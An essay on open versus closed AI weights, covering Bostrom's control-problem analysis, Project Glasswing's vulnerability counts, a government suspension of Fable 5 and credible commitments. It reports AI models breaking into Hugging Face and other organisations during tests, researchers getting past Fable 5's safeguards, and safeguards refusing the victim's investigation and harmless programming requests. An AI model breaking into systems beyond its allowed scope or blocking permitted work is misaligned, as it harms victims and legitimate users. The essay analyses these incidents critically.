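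The argument has two premises. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it so quickly that nobody has time to react. The other is that powerful AI is hard to control, because it may pursue what its makers specified rather than what they meant, and may resist correction. Alexander agreed that spreading AI widely makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, but he thought both premises were plausible. He also found a company with a monopoly much less frightening than an AI that nobody controls. A copy of the exchange posted by sdan (2024) shows that the essay reached OpenAI's founders and that Sutskever's email about not sharing the science was a reply to it.

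Alexander has since withdrawn part of the argument. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in 2026 on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, he describes himself as neutral about open weights. He says that he and other early critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them become a leading lab. But training turned out to need enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it "but not improve upon it".

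That goes slightly too far, since a wealthy rival could have trained GLM-5.2's published weights further, much as Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3. The 2015 argument now applies mainly to companies and states with their own data centres.

### Good now, dangerous later?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the short-term effects of openness from the long-term ones. By openness he mostly meant promptly publishing source code and scientific ideas.

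Bostrom considered almost any form of sharing desirable in the short term, because it costs little and lets more people use existing techniques. In the longer term, companies that cannot profit from their ideas may invest less in new research. He still thought that a single lab becoming more open would probably speed up progress, and that faster progress would probably do more good than harm.

He was concerned with two long-term problems: how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend (the control problem), and how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good (the political problem). If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can wait and still be ahead, but one with a two-week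 lead would lose it to somebody less careful. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the AI slower. And the more developers are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom also found long-term reasons for openness. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, where tests soon correct them, so safety work may gain more from outside critics. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. His conclusions therefore depend on what a developer shares:

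| What the developer shares | Near term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | good, because useful techniques spread | risky, because the race gets tighter and pausing gets harder |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | good | good, if they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | good | mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | good | good, because they build trust |

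He noted that a lab could be open while AI was weak and close later, but that a lab which keeps this option cannot credibly commit to sharing what it eventually builds. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed about all this at the time.

Both arguments are weakened by the fact that closure protects the lead of whichever developer is ahead, and that developer may be Dr. Amoral. Bostrom notes in a footnote that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic "whether or not they really are so". Closure also doesn't stop closed developers from racing each other. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that in October 2026 the top eight models on one well-known ranking were all closed, with open models a few months behind. A closed developer might therefore have time for a short pause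 before open models caught up, but its closed rivals could overtake it much sooner.

### What Amodei argues

On 27 July 2026, after Anthropic had declined to sign the industry letter defending open weights, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated banning them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes him as calling models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

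He has two fears about the more dangerous models. One is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. The Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'* reports his concession that this has little to do with open weights, because the worst case would be a model trained in secret for the army or the police. The other fear is misuse for cyber or biological attacks, which he considers somewhat more likely with open weights because developers cannot monitor or recall them.

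The industry letter argued that broad access helps defenders. Amodei doubts this for biology. Anthropic's post warns that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus, while defences would take years to build. Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests that would settle such questions before release. He also wants tighter controls on chips for China and action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

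The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics say Amodei is protecting Anthropic from cheaper competitors. In his favour, he opposed barring US businesses from using Chinese models, a measure that would have helped his company. He argued that it would shield American developers from competition but do little about criminals, who are rarely legitimate American businesses.

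The charge is harder to answer for Anthropic's less capable models. If a model without dangerous capabilities is a public good, Anthropic could provide one by publishing the weights of a small or old model, but it keeps those weights closed too. Its need for revenue explains this better than the danger of misuse does.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's best evidence that keeping a model closed can benefit the public is Project Glasswing, the programme through which it shared its Mythos Preview model. It began in early April with about 50 partners, who used the model to look for flaws in their own software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

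After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

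The figure of ten thousand combines the partners' own counts, which nobody outside the programme has confirmed. Anthropic separately used the model to scan more than a thousand open-source projects. The evidence for that scan is better, because independent security firms checked a sample of the results.

| Open-source scan, late May 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
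| Security firms or Anthropic checked them | 1,752 |
| They turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| They were real and indeed high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired them | 75 |

(Some of the 530 reports went out at the maintainers' request before anyone had checked them, so they rest on the model's own rating.)

About nine in ten of the automated findings that people checked were real, but maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected more repairs soon because many reports were recent, but it also admitted that it was adding to the load on an overworked system. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

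The defenders' head start lasted from early April until late August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. A closed developer can give defenders far more time than Z.ai's two weeks because it has no release date to meet. In Glasswing, the time mattered more than the secrecy because repairs were the slowest step.

### Who decides who gets in?

When the best models are closed, a handful of companies decide who may use them and for what. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only by joining a secretive lab. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute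 considers preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

A toy model from Bostrom, which he calls too simple to be realistic, shows why secrecy favours large organisations. Suppose building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of *n* has found it with probability 1 − e^(−rny). The probability of having found all *k* ideas is (1 − e^(−ry))^k for the lone researcher and (1 − e^(−rny))^k for the group.

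If a researcher takes ten years on average to find a given idea, then in five years a lone researcher has a 39% chance of finding it and a group of ten has a 99% chance. If building the AI requires five such ideas and everyone works in secret, the group succeeds 97% of the time and the lone researcher less than 1%, so the group is about a hundred times as likely to succeed. If others have already published four of the ideas, the group is only two and a half times as likely to succeed.

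Defenders of closed development reply that concentrated power is easier to supervise. Alexander pointed out that governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too strong. Bostrom thought that a few developers could agree on precautions more easily than many. He also noted that open algorithms would shift influence towards whoever owned the most computing power, and ordinary people own little of it.

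This reply works only if somebody outside the company supervises it. Anthropic selected Glasswing's named partners, which were mostly large American technology companies. That was a sensible choice for repairing software that billions of people use, but those Anthropic left out had no right to appeal.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Customers of a closed model can lose access to it for reasons that have nothing to do with them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards and only for trusted defenders.

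On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), whose script was greeting Fable 5 about once a minute, got his last answer shortly before ten that evening.

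The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, the order made a useful tool unavailable while hardly reducing the danger.

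The Next Web describes it as the first export control aimed at specific AI models; earlier ones targeted chips. The outlet also notes that Anthropic complained in June that a restriction does not remove a capability that others also offer, and that defenders of open weights made the same argument in July.

Every customer of the two models lost access, while Anthropic's other models kept running. Sessions in progress on Fable 5 ended with an error, and developers had to switch their software to another model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

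Americans regained access first, when the government let more than a hundred US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A week later Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it separately, but postponed the change after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

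A closed developer can reply that it needs the power to switch a model off to correct it. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the model returned, the filter applied to every user, but it also caused more false alarms on harmless programming requests.

According to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and it said that this order did not meet that standard. Such a process would make shutdowns rarer and easier to predict, but it would not help a hospital in Leeds that was relying on the model when a justified shutdown happened.

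### A switch that works only on customers

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Raffi Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, questions whether the power to revoke access protects anyone. He points out that this power comes from the API contract and so reaches only a lab's own customers. Krikorian writes that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". They can use the weights that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot publish, whatever Anthropic does with its own accounts. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

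Some of those people are evidently customers. According to The Decoder, Amodei says AI labs can see from their usage data that people already attempt such attacks with closed models. A developer can close their accounts, but they can then switch to an open model. How much they lose by switching depends on how far the open model trails the closed one. In September 2026, that gap was about four months for hacking.

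The ability to revoke access is therefore most useful when a developer has a capability that no open model has, as Anthropic did in April, and it is of little use once an open model catches up. This supports keeping the newest models closed for some months, but it is a poor reason to keep them closed indefinitely.

Amodei proposes addressing this problem by testing every developer's models, though he concedes that testing would need worldwide support, including China's, to be fully effective. Krikorian gives more immediate advice, telling developers who run on a closed model to keep an open one ready, a precaution that would have helped Fable 5's customers in June.

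### When the developer's own agents break in

Keeping the weights private does not stop a developer's own models from causing harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing their hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

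Hugging Face then tried to investigate the attack with a leading closed model, which the newspaper thinks was probably Fable 5. The provider's safeguards were broad enough to stop most attackers, but they also blocked Hugging Face, the victim, from investigating, so it used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead.

A closed developer can reply that publishing the weights would not have prevented any of this, and would have let more people run the same models carelessly. That is correct, but closure guards only against misuse by outsiders. The public also needs good containment and prompt disclosure to protect it from mistakes inside the lab, and a developer can fail at both while keeping its weights secure.

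### What a developer can open without the weights

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. It says it had doubled the staff working on safeguards, and that its own teams, governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. It adds that US government researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Progress may have been that fast, but the public learned of the testers' verdict from Anthropic, the company they were testing.

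Konwinski argues that safety is a matter of error correction, which needs many capable people looking for the errors. A closed developer can allow some of this in several ways:

- **Safety research and tools.** Bostrom's analysis favours sharing these most clearly. Anthropic offers the security tools from Glasswing to qualifying customers on request, and Cisco, one of the partners, has published a specification that helps other defenders build a similar system.
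- **System cards.** These are the reports that developers publish with a new model about its abilities, risks and test results. They are useful, but the developer chooses what goes into them.
- **Structured access.** Chosen outsiders get more than ordinary users do. Glasswing is one example. Another is Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals work without some of the usual safeguards. A developer could also let researchers examine a model's internal workings on its own servers.
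- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work within the company, where they can see unreleased models and how staff use them. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would match the promise.

Amazon's discovery shows that outsiders can find a flaw in a closed model by testing its behaviour, but they need the developer's agreement to check the training data or test the model without its safeguards. The value of each arrangement for outside evaluation therefore depends on who picks the evaluators and whether they may publish unwelcome results. Evaluators who need the company's permission to publish can improve its decisions, but they cannot give the public an independent reason to trust those decisions.

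### What the Transparency Index measures

The best-known comparison of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. They ask a hundred yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model, and give one point for each on which the company has disclosed enough. The questions cover how the company built the model (data, labour, computing power), what the model can do, what risks it carries, and what happens after release.

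The third edition, from December 2025, covered thirteen companies. Their average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some of the questions and companies. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models and what effects this had.

IBM, which publishes its models' weights, came first with 95. But Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35), whose leading models were closed, scored higher than DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26), which were known for open models. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

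Publishing weights evidently does not make a company forthcoming about anything else. Outsiders cannot learn from a weights file who labelled the data or how many people have come to harm. However, the index counts only what companies disclose, so it misses what outsiders can find out for themselves. Researchers can run their own tests on DeepSeek's weights for years, whatever DeepSeek tells them. A point on the index also does not prove that a disclosure is true.

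### What a closed developer should disclose

Delaware law requires Anthropic and OpenAI to report on their public benefit only to their shareholders. For the rest of us to check a claim that closure serves the public, a developer would have to publish at least the following:

- what the model can do with its safeguards off, with tests that outsiders have repeated
- how often people try to misuse it, how often they succeed, and how many harmless requests the safeguards refuse
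- who gets special access, by what criteria, and whom the developer has turned down
- every serious incident, including those its own agents cause, and every suspension, with the reason and the name of whoever ordered it
- for each model it keeps closed, whether the reason is danger or revenue, and what would have to change before it published the weights

Publishing most of this would do little to help a rival build a model, though some security details would have to wait for a fix. The last item would probably be the hardest to publish, because the company would have to admit that some of its models are closed only because they earn money. A developer may have a good case for that too if the money pays for safety work, but it should then show how much of the money is spent that way.

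Glasswing shows that such reporting is possible. Anthropic published how many flaws people had confirmed, reported and repaired, even though the number repaired was embarrassingly small. Readers can use those numbers to argue that the programme achieved less than its headline suggests.

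## Who gains when a model's weights are open?

Companies as different as Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face say they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that developers use the phrase for four different things:

- wider use: more people can use AI because it is cheap, simple and available
- wider development: more people can adapt AI, examine it and help design it
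- shared profits: money from AI reaches people outside the companies that control it, through taxes, gifts or binding pledges
- shared control: the people whom AI affects have a say in how companies build, release and use it

These goals can conflict. A program that finds new medicines can also find new poisons, and few people besides pharmaceutical researchers need to use it. If the public prefers to restrict the program and distribute the medicines, shared control leads to less use and development. Seger and colleagues put shared control first because they think wider access is good only if the people it affects want it.

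Most people who talk about "democratising" AI mean giving people access to it. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined AI papers that mention democratisation and found that 75% gave no goal for it and 59% did not explain how it would happen. The goals that researchers did give were mainly access and use.

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for others to use and develop the model. It does little for shared control, because the developer alone decides whether to publish, and people who download the model control their own copy but have no say in the next one. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing his company's image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of AI. Seger and colleagues point out that he did not say who should decide whether to publish such a model.

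### A third of what?

In July 2026 Mozilla claimed that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but earn only 4% of the revenue. Both figures seem to come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models, and they cover much less than the world's AI use.

The one-third figure probably comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens reached about a third by late 2025 but averaged about 27% over the year.

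The 4% matches a different study, Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which used OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Open models handled 20.67% of the tokens and earned an estimated 4.18% of the revenue, based on list prices. On average, they cost 15.66% as much as closed models. At that relative price, a third of the tokens would have earned about 7% of the revenue, so Mozilla's two figures are inconsistent. The Open Source Initiative cites the same Mozilla report for a 20% share of tokens, which is consistent with 4% of the revenue.

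Nobody knows what share of the world's AI work is done with open models. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Its data leaves out ChatGPT and similar chatbots, companies that buy directly from closed developers, and everyone who runs a model on their own machine. OpenRouter's customers probably also favour open models more than most users do, since they chose a service that makes switching easy. Tokens are a poor measure of work too. Role-play is very popular on OpenRouter, and a long session can use as many tokens as writing a useful program.

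The people who produced these figures also have interests. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenRouter, and Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, cites a Linux Foundation analysis of prices alongside Nagle and Yue's study, as though they were separate. That analysis, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, is Nagle's summary of the same study, so it adds no independent support.

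Open models have since gained ground on OpenRouter. According to Mozilla, they took eight of the top ten places by token volume in August 2026, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. The investor Tunguz puts the open share at 69% in an undated snapshot. The figure of 4% of revenue is from 2025 and may be out of date.

Mozilla's other headline figure, that 79% of developers use open models, comes from SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, which reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Half used both kinds of model, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. Of those who used open models, 51% ran them in finished products, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. About 40% of the whole sample therefore ran open models in finished products and 45% ran closed ones, even though more developers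 used open models overall.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. Carey reports that by February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had reached 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models 476 million. These figures don't measure the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same files repeatedly.

### What does an open model cost?

Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, but that average covers all the models people used. The price difference is smaller between the best models of each kind. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a composite index of tests and cost 60% as much. Mozilla also lists an open model two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of its price, so a company that spends $1,000 a month on Fable 5 could process the same number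 of tokens for about $300.

Competition between the companies that host open models keeps prices low. On OpenRouter, only OpenAI and Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, while sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3. Licences that limit resale, like the one for Meta's Muse Spark Open, are likely to weaken this competition.

The original developer can still raise its own prices, as DeepSeek did on 16 August 2026, when it multiplied its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6. DeepSeek's customers could look for another host that ran the same weights, whereas a closed developer's customers would have had to pay the higher prices or change models.

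Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were both cheaper and better in tests. This assumes that only price and test scores matter, though the economists acknowledge that customers may also care about the trouble of switching, a model's country of origin or trust in a brand. By a similar method, they value the savings that people already get from open models at between $350 million and $1.23 billion, so most of the potential savings from lower prices are still unrealised.

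### Uses that closed services did not meet

Te reo Māori, the Māori language, has almost no commercial market, so large developers have little reason to serve its speakers well. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that has been building its own speech models for the language. The broadcaster's licence is meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. These speakers benefit from owning their tools, and that ownership includes the right not to publish their data.

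Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone. This works without a signal, which an API would need. A company could put a closed model inside an app, but it would have to expect a profit from doing so. With open weights, a small group can take an existing model, train it on pictures of diseased leaves and shrink it to fit a cheap phone.

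Some research also needs the weights. For example, a scientist must be able to read a model's internal values to find out which ones change when it gives a false answer. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers with access to the weights can also attack a model's safeguards more thoroughly, and that such work has shown how fragile the safeguards are. These findings also help closed developers whose models share the weaknesses.

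### What people on r/LocalLLaMA say

Lee and colleagues mainly studied people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum. They used software to sort the posts by topic and chose 134 of the most discussed for closer analysis.

Many members wanted control over the models they used. One had seen a workflow break when a developer changed a model behind an API without warning. Another used AI in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. Some wanted models that would write horror stories or erotic role-play. Most members saw little added danger in this freedom because they thought bad actors would find ways to do harm anyway.

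Members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, against $400 through the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to work out cheaper than OpenAI's prices. Both may be right, since the first figure leaves out the price of the machine. Running a model at home saves money mainly for people who already own the hardware or use it heavily.

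Difficult installation and weaker performance put people off open models. Members found that closed models generally handled a wide range of languages better. Open weights let a community improve a model for its own language, as in the te reo Māori example, but someone has to do that work.

Forum members also build on each other's models. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. Some members earn money by adapting models for businesses, so a little of the profit reaches them too. But volunteers rarely train a large model from scratch, so they depend on companies to keep publishing weights.

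The people posting are enthusiasts, and the posts end just after DeepSeek released R1, so their complaints about performance may be out of date. The practical difficulties have lasted longer. In SlashData's 2026 survey, developers' most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure and computing, at 27%, while 17% complained about performance.

### Holding 2.8 trillion weights in memory

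Kimi K3 shows how high those costs can be. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot AI publishes in a format called MXFP4, according to NVIDIA. Each weight takes four bits, or half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

In this format, each group of 32 weights also shares an eight-bit scaling factor. That adds a quarter of a bit per weight and brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes, which matches the size of the download. At 16 bits per weight, a common format for models of this kind, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes.

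An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes eleven just to hold the model's 1,490 gigabytes of weights, and the text that users send needs more memory. A laptop with 32 gigabytes could hold about 2% of the model.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may use different weights. A computer could keep most of the weights on a disk and fetch them as needed, but the model would run very slowly.

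Running one copy takes 12 to 16 such chips, but NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of Mozilla's report, gives a minimum of eight servers with eight chips each, or 64 in total. The higher figure presumably allows for many users at once.

People with less hardware have to accept a weaker model. According to Mozilla, the leading models score around 60 on the index. The best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top, and the best that runs on one chip scores 23 points below. Most people who want K3 will rent it from a host, so they can choose a supplier but have to trust that supplier with their data.

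### Who still owns the chips and the platforms?

Widder, Whittaker and West argue that open models leave the same large companies in control of chips, data and distribution. In Lee and colleagues' summary of the argument, even the most open release does not democratise research and development, because developing a leading model still takes a data centre. A company can also gain influence by giving things away. Smith and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, a free software framework for building AI models. Whoever controls such a framework can shape how others design and test models, and benefits from outsiders' improvements.

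In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site where people find open models, for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia sells the chips on which many people run these models. Owning the site would also let it decide which models to remove or show first. Users could move elsewhere, but it would be inconvenient because they need to trust the source. A member of r/LocalLLaMA made this point by contrasting files from Hugging Face with those from "a random torrent".

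Smith and colleagues, including Widder, also answer the critique by pointing out that people in countries with little computing power can reuse and fine-tune existing models at a small fraction of the cost of training their own. Open weights therefore spread the ability to adapt AI much further than the ability to create it. The critics are right that this leaves the direction of research to whoever can pay for training. But a hospital that can move its model to another host has more power over its supplier than one that cannot, even if both hosts use Nvidia's chips.

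The claim that the same large companies stay in control is also less accurate than it was. Chinese companies now build most of the popular open models and compete with the American firms that used to dominate the field.

### What the signatories of the July letter sell

The July 2026 industry letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" asked the US government not to prohibit open weights. *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the letter and names Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, IBM and AMD among its supporters. Andreessen Horowitz also signed it, and all seven companies could profit from open models.

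| Supporter | What it sells | How open weights can help its business |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | chips | more organisations run models and need chips |
| Microsoft | cloud computing and software | customers rent its servers to run the models |
| IBM | business software and consulting | companies pay for help with models they can download |
| Palantir | data-analysis software | it can use good models without depending on one supplier |
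| Meta | advertising | cheap AI improves the products that carry its ads |
| Andreessen Horowitz | investment in start-ups (it earns money when they grow) | start-ups can build products without training a model |

Microsoft gains either way, because it also owns a large share of OpenAI.

The letter says that open weights would let factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms use AI without being tied to one provider. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails.

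Companies often want products used with their own to be cheap. If models cost nothing, customers have more money left for chips and servers. Members of r/LocalLLaMA recognised this motive and mostly did not mind, as long as the companies kept contributing. A hospital also gains from cheaper models, so the signatories' interests do not make their argument wrong. But the signatories have much more reason to want the weights published than the training data. The hospital might need that data to trace a fault, while a chip maker can do without it.

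### A free chatbot instead

ChatGPT has a free version and reportedly more than a billion weekly users, who can use it without installing a model or buying a chip. It has probably done more to widen use, in Seger and colleagues' sense, than all the open language models together. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that chatbots such as ChatGPT are worth $97 billion to their users beyond what they pay. Open models already save their customers far less, at most $1.23 billion. But the two figures come from different methods, and the open-model figure leaves out research, fine-tuned models and everything people run on their own machines.

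But the owner of a free service sets the terms of use, and users cannot adapt the model or examine its weights, so the service does little for wider development.

A closed developer may be better placed to share profits. An open developer passes much of the gain to customers through lower prices, and the largest savings go to whoever buys the most tokens. A company that sells access can instead give money away, if it is obliged to. Seger and colleagues describe a proposed "Windfall Clause", which would commit a company to donating part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. OpenAI's charity already owns about a quarter of the business, but the charity's directors decide who benefits.

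A company can share control of a model without publishing its weights or offering it as a free service. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) names two early attempts. In Meta's Community Forums, members of the public discussed questions about the company's technology, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI used public input to choose principles for a model. At the time, Meta was publishing the weights of its leading models and Anthropic was not. A company could go further and give a decision to a few hundred people, chosen by lot to represent the population and advised by experts. Neither Meta nor Anthropic has let such a group decide whether to publish a model's weights.

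## What would make a commitment to openness reliable?

People outside an AI company rarely have a say in whether it publishes its next model, so they depend on its promises. Meta may have been sincere when it declared its commitment to open-source AI in 2024, but it kept a flagship model closed less than two years later. A hospital or research group that plans around such a promise needs to know whether the developer will keep its word even when it no longer wants to.

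### The power to bind oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gives the classic account of how people make commitments credible. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just announces that he won't go higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can work out that he would refuse that price.

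A commitment in this sense is a statement that leaves the developer worse off if it later does otherwise. Unlike an announcement of what the developer wants now, it changes what the developer will want when the time comes.

Schelling thought people need promises whenever an agreement leaves one side with "any incentive to cheat". He noted that textbooks list being sued among the legal rights of corporations. This right is useful to a company because "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Without it, nobody would lend the company money, because no court could force it to repay.

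An AI developer that promises openness has a similar incentive to cheat. It gets the benefits early, when researchers join, donors give money and programmers build tools for its models. It has to deliver later, when a model may be worth billions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would earn $300 million more by keeping a promised model closed, and has agreed to forfeit $500 million if it does so. If outsiders have only an even chance of proving the breach and collecting the money, the expected cost is $250 million, and the developer gains by breaking its word. A penalty *C* deters only if

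*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of having to pay and *G* is the gain from staying closed. *G* rises with the commercial value of the model, but the parties usually set *C* in advance. A promise backed by a fixed sum is therefore most likely to fail for the best models.

*National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev, 2014), lists changing one's future payoffs and reducing one's freedom of action among the ways to gain credibility. A developer can change its payoffs by agreeing to forfeit something if it breaks its commitment. It can reduce its freedom of action by giving the weights to someone else who will publish them, which works no matter how valuable the model becomes.

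### Six tests

Schelling's analysis suggests six questions to ask about any promise of openness:

1. What exactly will the developer open? It can publish weights and still withhold the code, the data or a usable licence.
2. By when? Without a date, nobody can point to the day on which the developer broke its promise.
3. Under which exceptions, and who decides whether they apply? Schelling observed of threats that any loophole the other side can see makes them less credible, and the same is true of promises.
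4. Can outsiders verify it? A country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible" has promised something that nobody can measure. It is easy to check whether a weights file is online, but hard to check why a developer withheld one.
5. What does breaking it cost?
6. Who can enforce it, and can they let the developer off?

An organisation that breaks a commitment to openness often loses only some of its reputation. Schelling considered reputation a powerful pledge, and sometimes the only one available, but it works only if people know both what someone promised and what happened afterwards. Reputation also matters more to someone who will need trust again. A young lab that recruits scientists by promising openness has more to lose than an established company that can pay them well.

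The last question arises because the seller can pay the third person a little to cancel the house buyer's bet. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, so that buying them all off costs too much. OpenAI's agreement with California has the same weakness, since OpenAI and the Attorney General can end it whenever both consent. A developer would find it much harder to escape a promise that several hundred people could each enforce.

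### Seven promises compared

The table applies the tests to seven real promises. OpenAI appears four times, the last time as a mostly closed developer that promised disclosure.

| Promise | What? | By when? | Exceptions | Can outsiders verify it? | Cost of breaking it | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's certificate (2015) | "technology" | no date | "when applicable" | hardly | possible legal action | attorneys general |
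| OpenAI's launch announcement (2015) | patents; it only encouraged researchers to publish | no date | none stated | partly | reputation | nobody obvious |
| OpenAI's tax application (2016) | research results and software | "regularly" | none stated | partly | reputation; questions from the tax authority | the tax authority, weakly |
| Meta's letter (2024) | open-source AI, with no list of models | no date | none stated | hardly | reputation | nobody obvious |
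| Mistral's promise for Large 4 (2026) | one model's weights | end of October | none stated | yes | reputation, within weeks | nobody obvious |
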